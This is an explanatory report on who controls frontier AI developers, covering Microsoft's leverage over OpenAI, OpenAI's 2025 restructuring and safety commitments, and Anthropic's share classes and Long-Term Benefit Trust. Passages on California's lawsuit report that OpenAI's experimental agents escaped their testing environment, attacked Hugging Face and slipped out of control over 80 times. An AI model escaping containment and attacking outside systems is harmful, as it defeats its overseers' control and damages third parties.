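OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres, and a worldwide shortage of chips made it hard to move. It was also waiting for further instalments of Microsoft's investment. Fortune (2023) pointed out two days after Altman's dismissal that Nadella could threaten to cut off both the computing power and the money unless Altman returned. OpenAI might have been able to sue, but Microsoft could have badly damaged OpenAI's business in the meantime. There is no sign that Nadella made this threat, and carrying it out would also have hurt Microsoft, whose own products relied on OpenAI's models.

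By Friday night, Brockman, research head Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned. On Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a plan from Brad Smith for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and his colleagues. It would be called Microsoft RAI Inc., for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence", and Microsoft had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. He later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares.

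Because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, anyone it hired from OpenAI could have continued much of their work. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, publicly said much the same that month.

Together these changed what the board could achieve with each of its options.

| The board's option | What it required | What Microsoft could do |
|---|---|---|
| Continue under a new chief executive | Staff, money and computing power | Hire the staff, or withhold the rest |
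| Merge with another developer or dissolve OpenAI | Investors' approval, under the 2019 terms | Refuse |
| Let OpenAI fail | Nothing | Continue with the licensed models and former staff |
| Bring Altman back | Agreement on a new board | Support it |

Some invented numbers show why Microsoft's offer to hire the staff mattered so much. Suppose that the board values OpenAI at 100 under a new chief executive with most of the staff still there, and at 60 under Altman. It values a collapse at 30, because AI development would at least slow down while the staff scattered. If *q* is the probability that most of the staff stay, standing firm is better than giving in when

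100*q* + 30(1 − *q*) > 60, or *q* > 0.43.

Once Microsoft offers to hire everyone, a collapse no longer slows the work, because the same people would continue it with much of the same technology at a company the nonprofit does not govern. If the board values that outcome at 0, it should stand firm only when *q* is above 0.6.

The offer also makes *q* smaller. Employees who carried out a threat to resign would normally have lost their unvested shares, but Microsoft was prepared to cover the loss. The vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

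Microsoft's offer was only one cause. Many employees had already told Altman and Brockman that they would resign, and their shares could be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI continued as a commercial company. The board might have lost even without Microsoft. But employees would then have had to find other jobs and build new models, and the board could have waited to see how many really left.

By Tuesday the discussion had turned to who would join the new board. Nadella rejected two candidates, and the 2026 trial revealed that they were Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, an investor who had been on Amazon's board, according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it, although his rejection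 had looked like a veto. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board later.

Altman returned as chief executive that night, and McCauley and Toner left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. Campbell was a witness for Musk and was giving a personal impression. Still, Nadella's published explanations do not suggest that safety experience played any part in Microsoft's objections.

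### Rights to IP, not control

In May 2026 Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's IP but not control of the company, according to *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Wetter, the Microsoft executive who testified about the approval rights, said Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and no role on OpenAI's board.

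This is a fair description of the contracts, and it agrees with the CMA's finding that Microsoft did not have de facto control. But Microsoft was a defendant in the case, so its executives had a reason to play down its influence. They had been less guarded in private. According to notes from an October 2020 meeting, quoted in the January order, Microsoft executives worried about getting caught up in something because "we are effectively owning", presumably meaning OpenAI. The judge treated the notes as part of the evidence that Microsoft might have known it was assisting a breach of duty, although the jury later sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

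Nadella also stressed how much Microsoft depended on OpenAI. Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for its own researchers and another for OpenAI, so it had handed much of its core development to a company it did not control. He wanted access to the IP as protection. Waters reports that during the crisis Nadella worried that Altman or his team might join a rival such as Google or start a competing company. In his deposition, Nadella called the staff leaving for a competitor "the worst outcome".

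These explanations are plausible, and they suggest that Nadella was mainly protecting Microsoft's access to OpenAI's people and technology. They also explain how a right to IP could affect control. In Grossman and Hart's model, managers bargain according to what each could do without an agreement. Microsoft could have continued without OpenAI's board, at great expense, but the board could hardly have continued without Microsoft. Even a director who fully accepted Nadella's distinction between IP and control could therefore have found it hard to resist him.

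McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018, she believed OpenAI had a structure that could resist pressure from investors. The structure kept Microsoft from voting but did not reduce OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for chips.

### What Microsoft's approval was worth in 2025

Microsoft's veto over Major Decisions mattered most when OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI was short of time, because an investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could ask for a lot in return for its approval.

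OpenAI's list of the new terms began with Microsoft's support for the recapitalisation, followed by Microsoft's stake, its longer licence and OpenAI's promise to buy more cloud services. The only published reference to safety is to guardrails for post-AGI models, which appear to limit Microsoft's licence rather than OpenAI's releases.

According to the January order, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". If Microsoft had regarded the nonprofit's authority as an important safeguard, it could have made its approval depend on keeping or strengthening that authority. It is not known to have asked for this. By contrast, California's attorney general, who also had some power over the restructuring, said the state had won safety concessions.

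Microsoft may have left safety to the attorneys general because it considered that their job. Securing good terms for its stake was consistent with its duty to its shareholders. But that explanation still supports the view that holders of a consent right use it for whatever they care about most when the decision comes up.

### Reputation or revenue

Microsoft has a famous brand and sells to governments, banks and hospitals, so a scandal over a dangerous OpenAI model could cost it far more than its investment. On this view, a large investor is a useful check on a start-up that has less to lose.

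The argument depends on what else the investor earns from a release. Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $2 billion to OpenAI but carries a 1 percent chance of a scandal that would cost Microsoft $100 billion. With a 27 percent stake, Microsoft gains $0.54 billion from the early release and expects to lose $1 billion, so it would prefer to wait. If the release also brings Microsoft $0.6 billion from cloud services and its own AI products, its total gain of $1.14 billion exceeds the expected loss, so it would prefer the early release. Neither calculation includes harm to people who cannot make Microsoft pay for it.

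There is some evidence that Microsoft takes the reputational risk seriously. It voluntarily set up the Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI and added a review of its own. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* cited the loss-of-control incidents of the previous six months and called for laws that would require governments to test the most advanced models before release. This is a serious proposal, but it would put Microsoft at less of a disadvantage than blocking a partner's product would, because the same law would apply to its competitors. It would also give the decisive power to governments rather than investors.

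The rights Microsoft negotiated can be explained more simply as protection for its commercial interests. A veto over mergers lets Microsoft stop a competitor from acquiring OpenAI, a veto over distributions protects its share of the money, and exclusive licences keep the technology away from rivals. Microsoft's informal influence could also favour speed. In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best". This business decision had little bearing on safety, but the exchange is one of the few documented cases of Microsoft advising OpenAI on timing.

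Microsoft probably cares about both its reputation and its revenue. But it secured its commercial interests with rights that OpenAI could not ignore, while the known safety arrangements relied on the two companies cooperating. Anthropic started from the opposite assumption, that investors' influence should be limited, and gave its main partners non-voting stock.

### No known veto on safety grounds

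No court filing, testimony or company document described here records an investor using a contractual right to delay or stop an OpenAI release because it was unsafe. This does not prove that the rights had no effect. The Deployment Safety Board may have asked for changes privately, and OpenAI may have postponed a release because it expected an objection. Musk's lawyers also had no reason to publish documents that showed Microsoft acting responsibly.

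Microsoft had a reason to disclose any instance in which it had insisted on more testing. It spent months defending itself against the claim that it had helped OpenAI abandon its mission, and such an example would have helped its defense. The judge's limits on discussing AI risk may have kept an example out of the trial, but Microsoft could still have described one elsewhere. Its 2023 account of the Deployment Safety Board would have been an obvious place, but that account mentions reviews and no delays.

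OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a launch delay in June 2026 after the White House demanded safety checks. According to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026), Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview period. That approval power is far closer to a veto over releases than anything in Microsoft's known contracts.

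## Did funding conditions weaken OpenAI's safeguards?

Investors helped end OpenAI's capped-profit structure by making billions of dollars depend on replacing it. OpenAI also planned at first to end the nonprofit's control, but there is much less evidence that investors insisted on this. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to drop that part of the plan, and in October 2025 they obtained written commitments on safety. OpenAI's mission now comes first only in decisions about safety and security, but the two attorneys general have a say in whether OpenAI keeps to that.

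### The conditions

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reporters wrote at the time that the investors could reclaim their money, or turn it into debt, if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The contracts are not public, and it is unclear what kind of restructuring would have satisfied the investors.

The round that SoftBank led in 2025 is better documented. It was worth up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, and SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This announcement is better evidence than unnamed sources because SoftBank is a listed company and has to inform its shareholders accurately.

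OpenAI confirmed the conditions in general terms in a letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In the letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined because OpenAI could not offer ordinary shares, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The lawyers gave no amounts or deadlines, and they had reason to stress the pressure from investors because it supported their case for restructuring. But the letter is good evidence that the conditions existed, because it would have been reckless to invent them when writing to the official reviewing the plan.

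By the time the 2024 investors could ask for a refund, OpenAI would probably have spent their money on chips and salaries. Turning the investment into debt avoids an immediate refund, but a company has to pay its lenders before its shareholders. SoftBank's condition was simpler to enforce because the investors could keep the second half of the money.

Both threats became less credible as OpenAI's value rose. The 2024 investors had paid $6.6 billion for about 4.2 percent of the company. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, that share would have been worth $21 billion, ignoring dilution and any cap, so they would have lost out by asking for their $6.6 billion back. Similarly, $20 billion invested at a $300 billion valuation buys 6.7 percent, which would have been worth about $33 billion. SoftBank and its partners would have given up a paper gain of $13 billion by withholding the money.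 OpenAI could perhaps have negotiated an extension. However, the $500 billion valuation probably reflected an expectation that the restructuring would go ahead, which weakens this argument.

The effect of a funding condition also depends on what the company has to give up. For example, a nonprofit's directors might be willing to give up caps on investors' returns for $5 billion, but want at least $25 billion to give up control of the company. They would then accept an offer of $20 billion that required only removing the caps, but refuse it if they had to give up control as well. Knowing only the sum and the deadline is therefore not enough to judge how much a condition threatens a safeguard.

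### The plan and its reversal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plans on 9 October 2024, after news that the company intended to become a for-profit public benefit corporation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. OpenAI announced the planned restructuring in December 2024.

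On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI also credited talks with both offices, along with "serious deliberation" and advice from civic leaders.

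Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was correct in May, but the petitioners had written in April, when, going by Delaware's account, they had good reason to think OpenAI was proposing this.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalisation on 10 and 13 October, signed an agreement with Bonta on 27 October and completed the change the next day. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 percent of the new company, Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47 percent or so.

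### The Foundation's powers

The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26 percent stake. Only the holder of the Class N shares can appoint the company's directors. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it is non-voting.) The Foundation can also remove directors. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office signed with OpenAI, describes the power to appoint as "sole" but does not use that word for the power to remove, so other shareholders may have some role in removals.

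While the Foundation holds its Class N shares, the company needs its written approval to:

- change the company's stated mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions, other shares that can vote for directors;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These are the same kinds of decisions that Microsoft could block under its 2019 approval right. Neither set includes training or releasing a model. The Foundation's power over releases comes from its Safety and Security Committee.

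The agreement also lets the Foundation give up its Class N shares if its board chooses to, so the Foundation keeps control for as long as its directors want it to.

One safeguard did weaken. OpenAI's 2019 structure put the mission ahead of profit, but OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to balance the two. For example, its directors may now consider profit when choosing between cheap access for poor countries and a more profitable product. The exception is safety and security, where the attorneys general insisted on a stricter rule.

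### Investors or management?

OpenAI's management was interested in restructuring before investors set either condition. A court order in Musk's lawsuit describes a February 2022 plan that included removing the nonprofit from formal control. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring to Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in May 2025 that the nonprofit's board had been considering a reorganisation "for the past year", or since about May 2024. The three dates probably refer to different stages, but all precede the October 2024 funding round.

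Investors seem to have cared most about what they would own. The investor complaint that OpenAI's lawyers relayed was about the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". The lawyers did not mention any investor objecting to the nonprofit's control, but they had little reason to, since their letter was meant to show that this control would continue.

The October 2025 recapitalisation gave investors ordinary shares and kept the nonprofit in control, which also suggests that the funding conditions did not require an end to that control. However, investors may have wanted more and settled for less once the attorneys general had made their views clear.

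A funding condition can also suit the managers who have to meet it. Executives who already want a new structure can tell their board and regulators that the company must adopt it or lose the money. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument when they warned Bonta that the company's ability to ensure beneficial AGI would be "compromised" if it could not compete for funds. No public evidence shows that Altman asked for the conditions, but he had little reason to fight them.

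Most plausibly, investors were largely responsible for the ordinary shares and the timing, while the attempt to end the nonprofit's control came mainly from OpenAI's management. Both probably wanted the caps to end.

### What the attorneys general obtained

By May 2025 OpenAI had already offered to let the nonprofit appoint and remove directors and approve any sale or change of mission. Its lawyers wrote in a letter that directors would balance the mission against other interests, and they made no exception for safety. The October agreements added that exception and detailed terms on the safety committee, so the attorneys general deserve most of the credit for those parts.

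On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the company's charter, so it is harder to change than a contract. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, welcomed this as a critical requirement. It also noted that the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides.

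But a director can argue that a risky release serves the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's charter, the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A director who believes that a less careful rival will otherwise reach AGI first could vote to release a model early without considering profit, and the rule would allow it.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised California a contract between the Foundation and the company that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters. Microsoft's known contracts included no such veto over releases. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, so the attorneys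 general preserved the veto rather than creating it.

The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and see the same information as its directors. The other committee members can sit on both boards.

The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' scorecard published a year after the agreement, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano filled that seat on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The scorecard also notes that the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards. Most of the Foundation's directors are therefore supervising themselves when they supervise the company.

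The OpenAI Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. California Attorney General Rob Bonta may hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. Notice gives an attorney general time to ask a court to intervene, but not the power to veto a change.

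Critics doubt that these powers will be used. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but the attempt failed within days, which on balance supports Weissman's argument.

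The scorecard raises the more practical problem that part-time directors depend on the company's safety staff for information. It counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, the last of them shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The scorecard also claims that the California agreement requires the Foundation to staff and fund the committee properly, but the agreement contains no such clause. The Foundation instead has a right to reasonable help from the company's staff, free of charge, and its board decides how much is reasonable if the two disagree. A determined committee could get a lot of help this way.

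SoftBank's deadline may have helped the attorneys general. A lawsuit against the restructuring could easily have lasted beyond 31 December 2025, and OpenAI would then have risked losing up to $20 billion. It therefore had a strong reason to accept terms that were less harmful to it than a delay. Jennings called the talks "long and intensive", but neither office has said that it used the deadline, so this is an inference. If it is right, a condition that investors set for their own benefit gave two public officials leverage to protect safety, though much of that leverage disappeared when the recapitalisation closed.

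### Why a promise to a state is different

An investor can agree to waive a safety clause in return for a share of the gain, but an attorney general cannot lawfully accept such a share. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which Jennings's office considers to be "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. This gives people outside the deal some protection that an ordinary contract would not.

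The promise also outlasts the investment. SoftBank's condition had done its work once OpenAI restructured, while the California agreement has no end date.

| | SoftBank's condition | California's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI had to do | Restructure | Keep the listed safeguards |
| Deadline | End of 2025 | None for most commitments |
| If OpenAI fails | Investors could pay up to $20 billion less | No stated penalty; a San Francisco court resolves disputes |
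| Who can drop it | The investors | OpenAI and the attorney general, in writing |

The table also shows where the state's position is weaker than the investors'. Investors could enforce their condition by doing nothing, whereas Bonta has to sue, prove a breach and persuade a judge to order an effective remedy. A future attorney general could also agree to end the arrangement without anyone else's consent.

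Attorneys general also have their own interests. The California agreement opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to remain in California next to its promises on safety and charitable assets. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters, but not before releasing a dangerous model.

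### California's lawsuit

In September 2026, Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, notes that Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier in return for commitments on security. On 16 November he sued the company and the Foundation, whose control of the company the state had fought to preserve.

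The suit does not appear to rely on the 2025 commitments. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Its introduction does not mention the agreement, and news accounts of the complaint do not report a breach-of-agreement claim.

The state mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI knew that its experimental models could break into computer networks and behave unpredictably, yet it tested them without the protections it puts on released models, in an environment they could escape. It missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI told his office that it had lost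 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. This also reflects badly on the 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI promised that senior managers would be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and that it would provide timely information about its operations. If those meetings had worked well, the state would have had less need for subpoenas.

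OpenAI's reported defence so far is short. It said it had improved safety since the summer, according to Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. This is relevant to whether a court should order further changes, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The critics acknowledge in their scorecard that, after the attack, OpenAI also urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

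Bonta had practical reasons to choose other laws. The agreement mostly determines who makes safety decisions and what they may consider, so the state would have to show what directors were thinking to prove a breach. Its most concrete power, halting a release, would not have prevented an attack by models that OpenAI was still testing, although the committee also oversees development. Unfair competition law lets the state focus on what OpenAI did and what it told the public.

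That law also provides penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. If a court counted the 80 incidents as violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack, each would owe $44 million. The combined $88 million is less than half a percent of the $20 billion that depended on SoftBank's condition. A court that counted every misled customer could impose far more. The state has also asked for an injunction and for OpenAI to give up its gains, either of which could matter more than the penalties.

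The 2025 agreement does not protect OpenAI from any of this, because Bonta reserved all his rights when he signed it and it does not settle the parties' rights in other litigation. The agreement could still become relevant, because the complaint alleges a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the state proves that this culture shaped the directors' safety decisions, it will have much of the evidence it needs to argue that they broke the mission-first rule.

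## How does Anthropic keep its investors out of control, and who holds it instead?

Anthropic sells its investors stock that has either no vote or too few votes to decide anything. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz, who read the October 2026 share-sale filing closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Investors therefore can't force Anthropic to hurry, but the Trust is supposed to supervise most of the people who can overrule it.

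### Amazon's and Google's terms

Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic without a vote or a board seat. Both own Class N stock, and their contracts limit how much they can hold. Amazon's limit is 12 percent, and Google's is 15 percent according to 2025 press reports based on court filings. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that values Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, which would make holdings at those limits worth $180 billion and $225 billion. Neither company is known to have a veto like Microsoft's at OpenAI.

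Class N stock generally turns into voting stock when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon can therefore sell its shares at the ordinary market price, but it can't gain votes by passing them to a subsidiary.

Some of the money came as convertible notes, loans that can later turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and may convert the loan at $20 a share. It would get 50 million shares, worth $4.15 billion at the $83 price of Anthropic's public offering. Anthropic must record the extra $3.15 billion as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. According to Vonk, revaluations of notes and similar instruments made up $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026. A lender can often demand repayment, which gives it some leverage, but no sensible lender would ask for $1 billion in cash when it could have $4.15 billion in shares.

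The two companies still have some influence through the consultation and notice rights the CMA described. Such rights often end when a company goes public, and it is unclear whether these did. The revenue targets attached to some of Google's funding also reward growth rather than caution.

The funding condition matters less than it did before the share sale, when Anthropic could request another $20 billion from Google if it met the conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of stock, which halved that amount, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its public and private share sales, so it has little reason to rush a release for the remaining $10 billion. The computing capacity that both companies supply would be much harder to replace.

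### The five classes of stock

Public investors have too few votes to control Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its public offering, in which investors paid $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion Class A shares. Anthropic had warned them in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
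|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9 percent in total |
| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and other partners, plus Anthropic's public benefit fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the co-founders own | No | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the other directors |
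| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders' voting majority does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own about 9 percent of the company, worth some $139 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2 percent and the same majority of the votes. Selling new shares doesn't dilute the Class F share either.

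Founder LLC votes its share as a block. If a majority of the founders can't agree, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares. The share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the LLC for 90 days. (Ben Mann is not one of the seven, although Anthropic described it as "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", as Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports.)

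Founder control is common in technology companies. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's structure is unusual because it includes the Trust.

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which serves a goal rather than particular people. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share grew to a majority as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. The trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors, and get advance notice of certain important actions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence Anthropic mainly through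 the directors they choose and the advice they give.

Venture investors had more power before the share sale. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes a seven-seat board on which the holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Under earlier versions of the charter, some decisions, listed in a secret agreement, needed approval from either that director or 61 percent of the board. With seven directors, 61 percent means five, so the Trust's four directors could not have made these decisions alone.

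The charter no longer contained this rule by the autumn of 2026. Around the same time, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The shareholders evidently agreed, and the founders now control all three seats that the Trust does not. The investors may have valued a record share sale more than a single director.

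### Three decisions

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, and its board votes four to three to hold the model back for six months of testing. The Trust's four directors vote for the delay. The founders and the public shareholders want to release it now.

The founders can elect directors to only three board seats, and the Trust alone fills the other four. In a vote for one of their three seats, the founders hold 50.1 percent, so they win even if every Class A share votes against them. But winning only replaces a director who already agreed with them. Public shareholders decide a contest for one of these seats only when the founders are deadlocked. The founders' votes are then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so if Class A shares split 60 to 40, the public's candidate wins with 60 percent of the total.

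The founders could instead try to remove one of the four directors who voted for the delay. They would fail even with all the Class A votes, because this power also belongs to the Trust. Anthropic writes in its S-1 that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, so there may be exceptions.

The remaining option is to change the Trust's powers, for instance by taking away one of its four seats. An ordinary charter amendment has to start with the board, where the Trust's directors could vote it down. An override would need another route, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as giving one to the founders and employees together. The cover of the S-1 does not describe an override, but it states that Class E stock votes on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Most likely, the founders need a separate vote of the employees before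 they can weaken the Trust.

Mowshowitz's summary does not give the share of employees who must approve the change. If a bare majority is enough, a popular chief executive could probably win the vote within days. If the rule is two-thirds or more, a determined minority of safety-minded staff might be able to block the change. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 is not encouraging, since the vast majority of its employees sided with Altman against the board. Anthropic's employees may be different, since many joined because of its stated concern for safety, but most of them own stock too.

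| Decision | While the founders' share exists | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Elect one of the Trust's four directors | The Trust | The Trust |
| Elect one of the other three | The founders | Class A holders |
| Remove a director the Trust elected | The Trust | The Trust |
| Change the Trust's powers against its wishes | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Unclear |

The right-hand column may not apply for decades. When it does, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Class A holders will then be able to replace only some of their directors each year. The Trust's share has no end date, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

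None of these rules inherently favours caution. If the Trust's directors wanted an early release and the founders wanted to wait, the directors could use their majority to outvote the founders and, if necessary, appoint a new chief executive.

The Trust has a majority on the board only if its seats are filled. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors from each side, and under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. In the example, he would have cast the deciding vote and the model would have been released.

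### The investors' old override

Before the 2026 changes, the main criticism of the Trust was that investors could abolish it. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported on a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there. They noted that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. This power made the Trust look like a weak safeguard against commercial pressure from those investors.

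When Anthropic launched the Trust, it called the provision a "failsafe" in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* and explained that it needed one because the Trust was an experiment. The majority required to use the failsafe would rise as the Trust gained power. This arrangement addresses the risk of badly designed rules or foolish trustees reasonably well, but it addresses less well the risk that investors would use the failsafe because the trustees were doing their job.

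The investors would have found it hard to use in practice. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of the old charter, records two routes from November 2025. One needed 85 percent of the voting power, and the other involved the approval of 75 percent of the founders' voting stock. Anyone with more than 15 percent of the votes could block the first route. The founders had about a tenth of the company in 2026, and a larger share of its votes because Amazon's and Google's stock had none. With some help from employees, they could probably have blocked any attempt by outside investors. The headline about Wall Street's veto was therefore somewhat exaggerated.

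It then became unclear which document contained the override. In the charter of September 2026, loops found nothing that let other shareholders overrule the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. loops presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, may have restricted whom the Trust could appoint. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

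The new structure largely answers the old criticism, because investors can no longer gather even a simple majority of the general vote, let alone 85 percent. But the override still exists, and insiders now hold it. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the board is there to review. An outside investor would want to overrule the Trust mainly for money, while a founder might also do it out of pride or a sincere belief that the trustees had misjudged the risk. The founder may sometimes be right, since the trustees are part-time and know less about the models.

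### Would the trustees use their power?

Fried thinks an override makes the arrangement better, and he cites the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's as his reason. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission and whom it could not easily remove. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls.

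Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman, which ended with the safety-minded directors gone and Altman still in charge. They conclude that guardians whom nobody can remove are likely to overreach and lose what they were protecting. Trustees who know they can be overruled will push the company toward their goals but stop before they provoke a revolt.

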